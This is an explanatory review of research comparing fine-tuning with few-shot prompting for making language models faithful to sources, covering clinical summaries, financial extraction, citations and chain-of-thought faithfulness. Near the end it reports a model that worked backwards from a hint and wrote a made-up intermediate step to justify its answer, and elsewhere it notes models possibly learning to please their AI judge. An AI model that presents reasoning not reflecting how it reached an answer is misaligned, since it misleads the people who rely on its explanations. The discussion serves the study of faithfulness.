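Fine-tuning may also need far fewer than 2,048 examples when the model already has the ability. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied a one-layer model that already stored a set of facts. Given a prompt that pairs Einstein with Germany and Newton with England, then names Marie Curie, such a model has to infer that the pairs concern nationality and recall hers. Fine-tuning on as few as eight sequences often taught a model to do this accurately. The model was tiny, and its training data spelled out the hidden relation as an intermediate step, so the result is weak evidence of how many examples Llama would need. Still, it suggests that comparing ten examples with thousands may overstate how much training the task required.

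### Evidence from newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 again examined models' internal mechanisms, and their results mostly support the view that training adjusts mechanisms the model already has. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-trained versions of three models with 3 or 4 billion weights (Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3). They looked for the attention heads, small units within each layer, that most affected whether a model followed a false context. The two versions of each model relied largely on the same heads, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Suppressing five of these heads in the base models reduced how often the models followed the context by 31 to 83 percentage points.

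Instruction training nevertheless made the models much less likely to follow a context that was a single false sentence, such as one saying that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base models followed these sentences 65% to 87% of the time, and the instruction-trained models 22% to 37%. When the researchers expanded each claim into a short passage, such as one about Messi's basketball career, the instruction-trained models followed it 88% to 99% of the time.

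This matters for the near-tie because Fakepedia's false claims come in full, convincing paragraphs, the form that instruction-trained models accept most readily. Ten demonstrations might be less effective when the context is a one-line correction in a company's records. Pandere and colleagues did not compare demonstrations with further fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether the near-tie would hold there.

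Another 2026 study, *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues), suggests that models differ in how they use a context. The researchers took 205 directions that have little immediate effect on the model's choice of next token and shuffled the values along them between positions in the text, in four of the later layers. They then measured how often the model still preferred the answer from a passage that contradicted a known fact. In Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 88% to 22% on one set of questions and from 98% to 54% on another. Accuracy on questions about stored facts, with no passage, fell by no more than two percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of preferring the passage's answer fell less, from 83% to 65% and from 96% to 92%.

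These directions seem to do a different job from the one Minder and colleagues found. Setting theirs to −6 makes the model give the true answer. After the shuffling, the true answer gained no more than an arbitrary wrong one did, which suggests that Kuleshova and colleagues had damaged the model's ability to read the passage rather than making it rely on its own knowledge. A model may need both mechanisms to be faithful to a source. A developer also can't assume that a method that works in one model family will work equally well in another, as the gap between Gemma and Mistral had already suggested.

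Demonstrations with false passages are still a standard way to make models more faithful to what they are given, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) lists them alongside several methods that need no examples and intervene while the model writes. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) describes one of these, which uses auxiliary models and a single adjustable number to push LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 towards the context or towards their stored knowledge. It found that models handled blatant contradictions better than subtle ones. A passage that makes Bamako the capital of Lima is a blatant contradiction, so demonstrations and steering may both do worse on a contract or medical record that departs from the usual wording in one small detail.

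## Which method leaves fewer fabrications in summaries and answers drawn from documents?

The answer depends on the task and on the quality of the examples. In two clinical studies, GPT-4 with demonstrations wrote summaries with fewer fabrications than a fine-tuned Llama 2, but GPT-4 was also the stronger model. A model fine-tuned on clinicians' own summaries fabricated about twice as much as it had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better than few-shot prompting of the same model at copying answers word for word from financial reports and at citing sources for an answer. Prompting led to fewer contradictions when the examples themselves supplied the facts.

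### Patient summaries with faulty and cleaned examples

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had people count the fabrications in summaries for patients leaving hospital. They used records from a Boston hospital, which include a "brief hospital course" for other clinicians and discharge instructions for the patient. The models had to write the instructions in plain language from the hospital course.

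Two sixth-year medical students marked every statement that the hospital course did not support, except general advice such as taking medicines as prescribed. They began with 100 doctors' summaries and found 286 fabrications. Most of these were probably not mistakes, because doctors can draw on other parts of the record or on things nobody wrote down. But such summaries, like XSum's references, can teach a model to add unsupported details. The researchers therefore removed or replaced the marked statements to make a second version of the summaries.

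They then compared five systems on the same 20 new patient records. Two were versions of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, fine-tuned using LoRA, one on the original summaries and the other on the cleaned ones. The other three were GPT-4 with five original demonstrations, five cleaned ones or none. The researchers shuffled the 100 outputs to hide which system wrote each one, and the students marked them all. They also counted the key facts that each summary left out.

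| System | Examples | Fabrications per summary | Total in 20 summaries | Missing key facts per summary | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 100 original | 2.60 | 52 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 31 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 original | 0.70 | 14 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 8 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, prompted | none | 0.45 | 9 | 0.82 | 165 |

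Faulty examples seem to have hurt both methods. Cleaning them reduced fabrications by 40% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4, and the summaries left out about as many key facts as before. For Llama, unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported statements about medication from 9 to 1. In one invented test case, the patient was taking metformin for diabetes. The model trained on the original summaries told the patient to increase the dose to 1000 mg twice a day, which the record did not support, while the model trained on cleaned summaries told the patient to take the same medicines as before admission. Both models also told the patient to continue antibiotics at home, which the record did not support either.

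GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones, since the totals differ by one fabrication. The original examples made its summaries worse, much as XSum examples did in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The much larger gap between Llama and GPT-4 is weak evidence about the two methods. GPT-4 was a leading model at the time, while this version of Llama 2 had no instruction training. Hegselmann and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4 or give Llama demonstrations, so the difference between the models could explain the whole gap. They also had no zero-shot result for Llama, which would have shown whether fine-tuning on the original summaries raised or lowered its fabrication rate.

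Twenty records is also a small sample. A rough standard error for the difference between two averages is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of counts and $n$ is the number of summaries in each. For GPT-4 with original and cleaned demonstrations, the standard deviations were 0.86 and 0.75, which gives a standard error of 0.26 for a difference of 0.30. For the two versions of Llama, the standard error is 0.70 for a difference of 1.05. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors, and neither reaches that. The true error is probably somewhat smaller, because the formula treats the two sets as independent when both came from the same 20 patients. The counts are also uncertain, because both students had independently marked only 59% of the fabrications in the final list for the models' summaries.

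Hegselmann and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, LED, on far more of the original data, and it had the best word-overlap scores of any system. But when the students rated how consistent the summaries were with the record, a version of LED trained on about 21,000 original summaries got a median of 3 out of 5, the same as the doctors' summaries. Llama, fine-tuned on 100 summaries with the fabrications and the language corrected, got 4. More training on faulty examples can make a model better at reproducing the faults.

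### The same task with a single model

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) report the missing zero-shot result for a newer model. They used the same task and marking rules to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on clinicians' uncleaned summaries. Clinicians marked the outputs without knowing which system wrote each one.

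| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All fabrications | Unsupported conditions | Unsupported procedures | Unsupported medications | Contradictions of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 29 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Revised its own summaries with a detector's help | 22 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Trained to prefer its revised summaries | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

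Ordinary fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of fabrications. The whole increase came from unsupported additions, while contradictions of the record stayed about the same. The model may have learned from clinicians to include details from outside the source, which would explain this pattern. Fluency also rose from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5, so a reader could easily miss the added fabrications.

The last two rows of the table show two ways to prompt or train the model without having it copy clinicians' summaries. In the first, the model writes a summary, a detection program flags content that the source doesn't seem to support, and the model revises the flagged parts. This can repeat several times. In the second, called preference training, the researchers pair each first draft with its revision and adjust the model's weights to make the revision more probable than the draft. The resulting model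 needs no detector when it writes.

Preference training left 15 fabrications, about half the zero-shot total, but did not reduce contradictions. The detector used for that version looked up medical terms in the source and the summary. It can flag a drug that appears only in the summary, but it is less suited to detecting when the summary contradicts the source about a drug that appears in both.

Seethakantha and colleagues did not test few-shot prompting, so their results show only that fine-tuning on faulty summaries can be worse than no adaptation. They tested GPT-5 zero-shot, and its summaries contained 36 fabrications, compared with 29 from the much smaller Llama, so a stronger model may not always fabricate less. However, these totals are not adjusted for length. GPT-5's summaries also scored higher for relevance (4.08 against 3.23), and covering more of the record creates more chances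 for error.

### Clinicians' preferences in two larger studies

In two other studies, clinicians judged the summaries and rated GPT-4's highest. The researchers used both prompting and fine-tuning on openly available models, but only prompting on GPT-4. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) had eight models summarize radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients. For few-shot prompting, they chose the training examples most similar to each new input. They fine-tuned the openly available models with QLoRA, but not GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, whose weights were not public.

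Among the open models, the result depended on the number of demonstrations. On radiology reports, fine-tuning usually beat a single demonstration for the better models, FLAN-T5 and Llama 2. With enough demonstrations, most models outscored the best fine-tuned one. These scores were computed automatically by comparing each summary with a medical expert's, and they correlated only weakly with physicians' preferences, at around 0.2.

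Ten physicians then compared the expert summaries with those of the best system, GPT-4 with as many demonstrations as would fit. They saw 100 inputs for each of three tasks and did not know which summary was which. They rated the two as equivalent in 45% of cases, preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% and preferred the expert's in 19%. The researchers also looked for three kinds of error:

| Error | GPT-4 with demonstrations | Medical experts |
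|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted something ambiguous | 6% of samples | 9% |
| Changed a fact so that it became wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Invented something the input did not imply | 5% | 12% |

In one case, a physician assumed that the model had invented a urinary tract infection, but the expert had. The 12% may overstate how often experts make things up, though. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that radiologists often compare a scan with earlier images that the dataset leaves out, so some details that look invented may have come from those images.

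The study is good evidence that few-shot prompting of a strong model can produce summaries that physicians like at least as much as an expert's. But none of the physicians saw a fine-tuned model's summaries, so the study doesn't show whether a fine-tuned GPT-4 would have done better or worse.

*A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization* (Aali, Van Veen and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning with prompting for writing the brief hospital course from the rest of the clinical note. The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2,000 notes and gave GPT-4 one randomly chosen example in its prompt. Five clinicians then rated three summaries for each of 30 notes, one from each model and one from the treating clinician, for completeness, conciseness, factual correctness and fluency.

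The clinicians preferred GPT-4's summaries to both others on all four measures (p < 0.001). All of GPT-4's ratings were between 3 and 5 out of 5, compared with 47% of Llama's and 40% of the original clinicians'. In written comments on 37 of the 150 reviews, the clinicians also mentioned fabrications least often for GPT-4. Automatic scores ranked the fine-tuned Llama above GPT-4 because its summaries more closely resembled the originals.

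GPT-4 was a much stronger model than Llama 2, so we can't attribute its lead to the demonstration. The similarity between Llama and the clinicians is more informative. Their overall ratings did not differ significantly, and the comments mentioned factual mistakes, omissions and fabrications about equally often for both. Fine-tuning seems to have brought Llama close to the quality of its examples, which these readers did not rate very highly. But most of the readers were radiologists, and doctors who regularly use discharge summaries might have judged differently.

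### Training a model to avoid unfaithful words

A developer can keep the unsupported statements in training summaries as examples of what the model should not write, rather than removing them. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* by penalising only the unfaithful words in a summary, since the rest is often fine.

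Researchers had four models with 1 to 8 billion weights summarise news articles and chat conversations, then used GPT-4o to mark any words inconsistent with the source. This gave almost 112,000 labelled summaries. They compared a baseline, ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries without the marks, with three methods that also learned from the marked words.

Two of these methods add a term to the loss. Let $H$ be the marked tokens in a flawed summary, $p_t$ the probability that the model gives to token $t$, and $\varepsilon$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the flawed summaries count:

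$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ascent}} = \varepsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log p_t \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\varepsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log(1 - p_t)$$

The first, gradient ascent, is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. The second is unlikelihood training. Both teach the model to avoid unfaithful words, because both losses fall as those words become less probable, but they differ once a word is already rare. Lowering $p_t$ from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the first loss by $2.30\varepsilon$, as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 does, but reduces the second by only $0.009\varepsilon$. Gradient ascent therefore keeps lowering the probability of words that the model would almost never write, which can damage the rest of its language. This probably explains why gradient ascent worked only with $\varepsilon$ at about 0.01, and why larger values could leave the model unable to write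 coherent text. Unlikelihood training still helped with $\varepsilon$ at 0.7.

The third method, task vector negation, works on the weights directly. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. They recorded how each copy's weights had changed from the original weights $\theta_0$, calling the changes $\tau_{\text{faithful}}$ and $\tau_{\text{unfaithful}}$, and combined them:

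$$\theta = \theta_0 + (1 - \varepsilon)\,\tau_{\text{faithful}} - \varepsilon\,\tau_{\text{unfaithful}}$$

The table gives GPT-4o's ratings of faithfulness for summaries of chat conversations, where 5 is the best score.

| Model | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood training | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
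| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent. In one example, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons for a birthday, and he agrees and tells her to text him the shop's address. The baseline model wrote that Robert would help "by providing the address of the store". After unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that he had asked for it.

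GPT-4o both labelled the training data and rated the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce summaries that GPT-4o rates highly. This is less of a concern because scores on a separate automatic measure also improved for every model and method, though scores on a third often fell. Huang and colleagues did not have people check the labels or the final summaries, and they did not test few-shot prompting. Their results still suggest that comparisons using ordinary fine-tuning may underestimate how much training can improve faithfulness to the source.

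### Copying answers from financial reports

The clearest results in favour of fine-tuning come from FinCausal, a yearly contest on cause and effect in financial documents. Typically, a system must find what explains, for example, a company's strong performance in health and safety, and copy the exact words that give the reason from the report. In *Sheffield NLP at FinCausal 2026*, Alqarni, Stevenson and Laksito (2026) applied both methods to GPT-4.1-mini. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 examples, half in English and half in Spanish. For few-shot prompting, they used five or ten examples from the same training data, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the question.

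The table shows how often the answer matched the reference exactly and the average score from a language model judge. Each figure in the third row is the best that any search method achieved.

| GPT-4.1-mini | Exact match, English | Exact match, Spanish | Judge's score out of 5, English | Judge's score out of 5, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 35% | 3% | 4.46 | 4.30 |
| 10 random demonstrations | 59% | 39% | 4.48 | 4.41 |
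| 10 similar demonstrations | 76% | 51% | 4.65 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned, no demonstrations | 88% | 86% | 4.74 | 4.79 |
| Fine-tuned, 5 similar demonstrations | 89% | 86% | 4.81 | 4.80 |

Fine-tuning was better on every measure, and adding demonstrations to the fine-tuned model changed little. But exact matching probably exaggerates the advantage of fine-tuning. In Spanish, the zero-shot model's answers matched the reference exactly only 2.5% of the time, yet they scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity in meaning. Many of its failures must have been near misses, with a few words too many or too few. Alqarni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly taught the model to follow the rule about copying. That helps keep answers faithful to the source, since an answer copied word for word can't contain invented words.

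An answer copied word for word from a document can still misrepresent it. When asked why a company called Legendary had increased its stake in another firm, the fine-tuned model copied a phrase from the report about the investment rising in value. That rise was a result of the purchase, not a reason for it.

Earlier entries in the contest support the same conclusion. For the 2025 round, Niess and colleagues compared prompted language models with models such as BERT, which can only select a passage from the document. According to Alqarni and colleagues, the prompted models were competitive with these, but a Llama model fine-tuned on data in several languages did significantly better than both. Al-Laith (2025) got better results from XLM-RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model that also selects passages, than from GPT-4o. When the answer is always in the document, a developer may not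 need a model that can write freely and therefore fabricate.

### Answers with citations

A model that cites its sources makes fabrications easier to catch, provided that the cited passages support what it says. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineRef*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on a benchmark called ALCE, in which a model answers a question from a set of retrieved passages and cites them sentence by sentence. The usual score combines recall $R$, the share of sentences that their citations fully support, with precision $P$, the share of citations that are actually needed or relevant:

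$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A separate model checks whether each passage supports the sentence. ALCE also measures how much of the correct answer a response contains. The table shows both scores for two models on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5, a set of open-ended requests for explanation.

| Model and questions | Citation score, prompted | Citation score, fine-tuned | Correctness, prompted | Correctness, fine-tuned |
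|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, ASQA | 49.9 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral-Orca-7B, ASQA | 55.6 | 62.6 | 40.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, ELI5 | 38.2 | 48.7 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Mistral-Orca-7B, ELI5 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 20.8 | 17.3 |

Fine-tuning on only a few examples improved the citations in all four cases, by between 5 and 14 points, but made the answers less correct in three of them. On ASQA, this drop can't be explained only by the models adding fewer true facts from memory, because scores also fell when Peng and colleagues counted only correct content that the passages supported, from 25.7 to 22.3 for Llama and from 31.9 to 29.9 for Mistral. The fine-tuned models were therefore leaving out relevant material from the passages.

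Prompting can produce the same trade-off. In *C²-Cite* (2026), prompts containing full passages gave a citation score of 57.9 and correctness of 38.6 on ASQA. Replacing the passages with summaries raised the citation score to 68.1 but lowered correctness to 23.5. This changed the citation score more than fine-tuning did on ASQA in Peng and colleagues' comparison, although the setups differed. A citation score alone is therefore a poor guide to which method gives better answers.

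More elaborate training can improve both citations and correctness. In Peng and colleagues' method, the model drafts an answer, labels each citation as correct, irrelevant or unsupported, and then writes a corrected version. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it this routine, and reinforcement learning then rewards accurate labels and real improvements. On ASQA, Mistral-Orca-7B scored 84.9 for citations and 43.1 for correctness, both higher than with prompting. GPT-4, with prompting alone, scored 71.9 and 41.3. GPT-4o wrote the corrections in the training data and other models checked them, so fine-tuning and prompting were no longer using the same few examples.

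*SelfCite* (2025) likewise reports that a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B cited long documents better than prompted commercial models. Its score rose from 73.8 to 77.5 when the researchers sampled several sets of citations for each answer and kept the best. That step changed only the citations, so it could not make the answers less correct. The clinical studies found the opposite pattern, with GPT-4 doing better than the fine-tuned Llama 2. The training data may explain the difference, because the citation models learned from examples with good citations, while the clinical models learned from summaries full of unsupported details.

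### When the examples are the source of the facts

In the tasks so far, the prompt contained a document and the examples showed how to use it. In *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026), the examples themselves contain the facts. The model had to answer questions as a particular public figure would, using questions and answers from that person's past interviews. The examples came from the oldest 80% of each person's interviews, and the test came from the newest 20%.

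Li and colleagues applied both methods to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. For prompting, they included 100 of a person's earlier interview answers in the prompt. For fine-tuning, they used LoRA to train one version for each of 100 people, on about 1,375 answers per person, and another on the combined answers of 1,000 people. A language model then checked whether each response contradicted a list of facts drawn from the person's later interviews. This check measures factual accuracy about the person more than faithfulness to the prompt, but the two overlap when the interviews in the prompt contain the relevant facts.

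| Qwen3-8B | Responses with a contradiction | Similarity to the real answer, out of 5 | Personality match | Multiple-choice questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 14.7% | 2.67 | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| 100 answers in the prompt | 13.8% | 2.73 | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuned for each person | 16.6% | 2.44 | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuned on all 1,000 people | 18.2% | 2.33 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

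Prompting gave the fewest contradictions, and both kinds of fine-tuning gave more than using no examples. Fine-tuning for each person best matched their personality. Li and colleagues conclude that it captured how people talk but not what they know, because a model of this size can't store all the details in its weights.

With few-shot prompting, if an interview in the prompt mentions where the person grew up, the model can refer to it while writing. A fine-tuned model gets only the person's name and the question, so it has to recall the answer from its weights. The training loss also counts every token in an answer. Someone's favourite phrases and way of telling a story may recur in hundreds of answers, whereas their home town may come up once. Training therefore reinforces the style far more than any single fact, and the model can end up giving wrong details in a convincing voice. This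 fits with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a model could draw some conclusions from facts in its prompt that it could not draw after fine-tuning on them.

The multiple-choice results complicate this explanation. The models fine-tuned for each person got 79.0% right, compared with 75.4% for the prompted model, so they had not simply lost the facts. They were also trained on almost 14 times as many answers from each person as the prompted model was given. Perhaps this training was enough for them to pick the right fact from a list but not to produce it reliably in a free response. Li and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model with interviews in its prompt, which might have combined the style with the facts.

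The 0.9-point gain from adding 100 answers to the prompt is also small, and contradiction rates depend heavily on the judge. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1, responses written without examples had a contradiction rate of 7.1% when judged by GPT-4o and 19.9% when judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 300 responses, the automatic judge's decisions on whether there was a contradiction matched human judgments 88% of the time.

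The experiment with GPT-4.1 supports the idea that prompted examples were serving as a source of facts. When Li and colleagues raised the number of past answers in the prompt from 100 to 500, the contradiction rate fell by 0.4 to 3.5 points, according to all three judges. A further increase to 1,000 made no significant difference. Min and colleagues saw little benefit beyond eight demonstrations, but with interviews, each extra answer can supply a fact that the others lack.

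## Can examples of faithful reasoning make a model's stated reasoning faithful?

In June 2024, Ley and colleagues at Harvard tested whether examples of faithful reasoning make a model's own reasoning more faithful. They collected chains of thought that had scored well on a measure of faithfulness, then used them both as demonstrations in prompts and as training data for fine-tuning. Both methods produced only small and inconsistent gains. The clearest came from fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on logic questions, which raised its score from 0.40 to 0.51. But any model that can answer without reasoning scores low on this measure, so a higher score may show only that the model depends more on its written reasoning.

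### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure, known as early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. If a model has settled on its answer before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. To check this, they cut chains of thought short after each sentence and asked the model to answer from what was left. They counted how often it gave the same answer as with the full chain. Ley and colleagues instead recorded the probability the model assigned to its final answer, so they could score each chain separately.

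Plotting this probability against the share of the reasoning that the model has been given produces a curve, and the score is the area over it. If straight lines join the points:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in the chain of thought, and $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ steps, so $p_0$ is the probability with no reasoning.

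In one of the questions that Lanham and colleagues used, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model has to pick the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four from five options. Suppose it writes three steps, in which it restates that 30% own a television, calculates that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, and picks the option with that figure. The table shows, with invented probabilities, how three models could write this same text and get very different scores.

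| Model | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer as it writes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Knows the answer from the start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Stays unsure throughout | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

For the model that works out the answer, the average heights of the three segments are 0.25, 0.60 and 0.95, so the area under the curve is 0.60 and the score is 0.40. The model that has the answer from the start scores only 0.05. The unsure model scores highest, even though the reasoning made no difference to it. The original version of the measure would give that model a zero, because its answer never changes.

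Scores are also unlikely to get close to 1. A model that gives each of the five options a probability of 0.20 until the last step, and is then certain, scores 0.67.

### Four ways to choose the examples

Ley and colleagues used three sets of questions: AQuA (algebra problems), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For each training question, the model wrote its own chain of thought and answer. The researchers either generated one chain with the randomness turned off, or sampled ten and kept the one with the highest early-answering score.

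From each collection, the researchers chose demonstrations either at random or by highest score, which gave four ways of choosing examples. For fine-tuning, they trained on all the examples instead of a random few, or on a top percentage instead of a top handful. They also repeated all four using only examples the model had answered correctly, which made eight versions of each method.

They compared these with a zero-shot prompt that told the model to reason step by step. As another baseline, they gave the model questions with the correct answers but no reasoning, either in the prompt or as training data.

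### Small gains, mostly within the margins

The table gives the average of the eight versions of each method. GPT-4 has no fine-tuned results because of errors in OpenAI's service at the time.

| Model and questions | Faithfulness, zero-shot | Faithfulness, few-shot | Faithfulness, fine-tuned | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, few-shot | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AQuA | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
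| GPT-3.5, LogiQA | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, AQuA | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, LogiQA | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, AQuA | 0.49 | 0.51 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 | – |
| GPT-4, LogiQA | 0.21 | 0.24 | – | 0.56 | 0.63 | – |
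| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.04 | 0.08 | – | 0.90 | 0.86 | – |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the highest-scoring chains of thought brought its faithfulness on LogiQA to 0.51, whether the chains came from single samples or the best of ten. Its accuracy fell from 0.47 to 0.43 with single samples and 0.45 with the best of ten. On AQuA its faithfulness hardly changed, going from 0.64 to between 0.60 and 0.66 depending on the version. It may have had little room to improve there, since even a model that guesses until the last step would not score much higher.

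The paper gives margins of about 0.05 for accuracy and 0.02 or 0.03 for most of the faithfulness scores. The accuracy margin is roughly the standard error for 100 questions when a model gets half of them right, so the drop in accuracy from 0.47 to 0.43 could easily be chance. The rise in faithfulness from 0.40 to 0.51 is less likely to be chance, because the standard error of that difference is only about 0.04.

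Ley and colleagues also tested whether each faithfulness score differed from the zero-shot score. Fine-tuning raised the score statistically significantly (p < 0.05) in 10 of 48 comparisons, and few-shot prompting did so in 12 of 72. If the examples had no effect, about six of the 120 differences would be significant by chance, so some of the gains are probably real. However, six of the ten gains from fine-tuning came from GPT-3.5 on LogiQA, and six of the twelve from prompting came from GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where the score never rose above 0.11. The eight versions in each group were also compared with the same zero-shot score, so if that score happened to be low, all eight would look better.

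Only GPT-3.5 and Llama were tested with both methods. Out of 48 cases for each method, fine-tuning significantly improved faithfulness in ten and few-shot prompting in five. Accuracy fell in 24 cases with fine-tuning and 12 with prompting, though usually by no more than the margin. Fine-tuning therefore did slightly better on faithfulness but may reduce accuracy.

According to the paper's text, few-shot prompting usually raised faithfulness but often lowered accuracy. In its tables, faithfulness rose in 53 of 72 cases, though most of the increases were too small to be significant, and accuracy fell in only 22. The trade-off is clearest for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where accuracy dropped from 0.90 to between 0.81 and 0.84 in five of the eight versions.

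### Did it matter which examples the researchers chose?

If examples work by showing the model what faithful reasoning looks like, the highest-scoring ones should help more than random ones. The paper says they did, but its tables offer little support for this. The tables contain 36 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the researchers chose the demonstrations at random or by score. The highest-scoring demonstrations did better in 17 pairs and worse in 13, with an average advantage of 0.005. For fine-tuning, the average advantage was also below 0.01. Half of these comparisons are a weak test because both sides used chains of thought that were already the best of ten.

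Fine-tuning Llama on LogiQA questions and correct answers alone raised its faithfulness score from 0.41 to 0.65, the largest rise in the study. All eight versions trained on chains of thought scored significantly lower. The bare answers contained no reasoning to imitate, so something else must have raised the score. Perhaps the training made Llama less confident in its answers, which would raise the score as in the Huhulian example.

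Teaching faithfulness by example also has a more basic problem. A demonstration contains only text, but whether a chain of thought is faithful depends on what happened inside the model that wrote it. Two models might write the same paragraph, one to reach its answer and the other to justify an answer it already had. Fine-tuning has the same limitation because it trains the model to reproduce the words. Both methods can pass on visible habits, such as leaving the answer until the last step, and these habits alone could raise the early-answering score.

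Changing the form of a model's reasoning can affect measures of its faithfulness. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), researchers corrupted a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. The answer changed much more often when the model had broken the question into smaller parts than when it had written an ordinary chain of thought.

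### What does a higher score show?

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Reasoning has causal faithfulness if the model's answer depends on the text, and explanatory faithfulness if the text describes what led to the answer. Early answering measures causal faithfulness, but a doctor who reads a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust its advice needs explanatory faithfulness.

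A low early-answering score can be a useful warning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint and wrote down an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Early answering should detect this, since the model would answer 4 without any reasoning.

But an honest explanation can score just as low. In an example from Chua and Evans, the model said that it was deferring to the professor. The professor's hint was in the question, so the model would probably have chosen the same answer before writing anything, and its explanation would score low even though it admitted exactly what had influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged from the start that reasoning written after a model settles on an answer can still be faithful, and that reasoning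 can affect the answer without being faithful.

The measure also tends to give capable models low scores. In the original study, a model with 175 billion weights scored 0.44 on AQuA but only 0.02 on a set of easy science questions, where it got 96% right without reasoning. GPT-4 scored 0.04 on TruthfulQA for a similar reason. Ley and colleagues note that it did equally well there with and without a chain of thought, so its score was low by definition.

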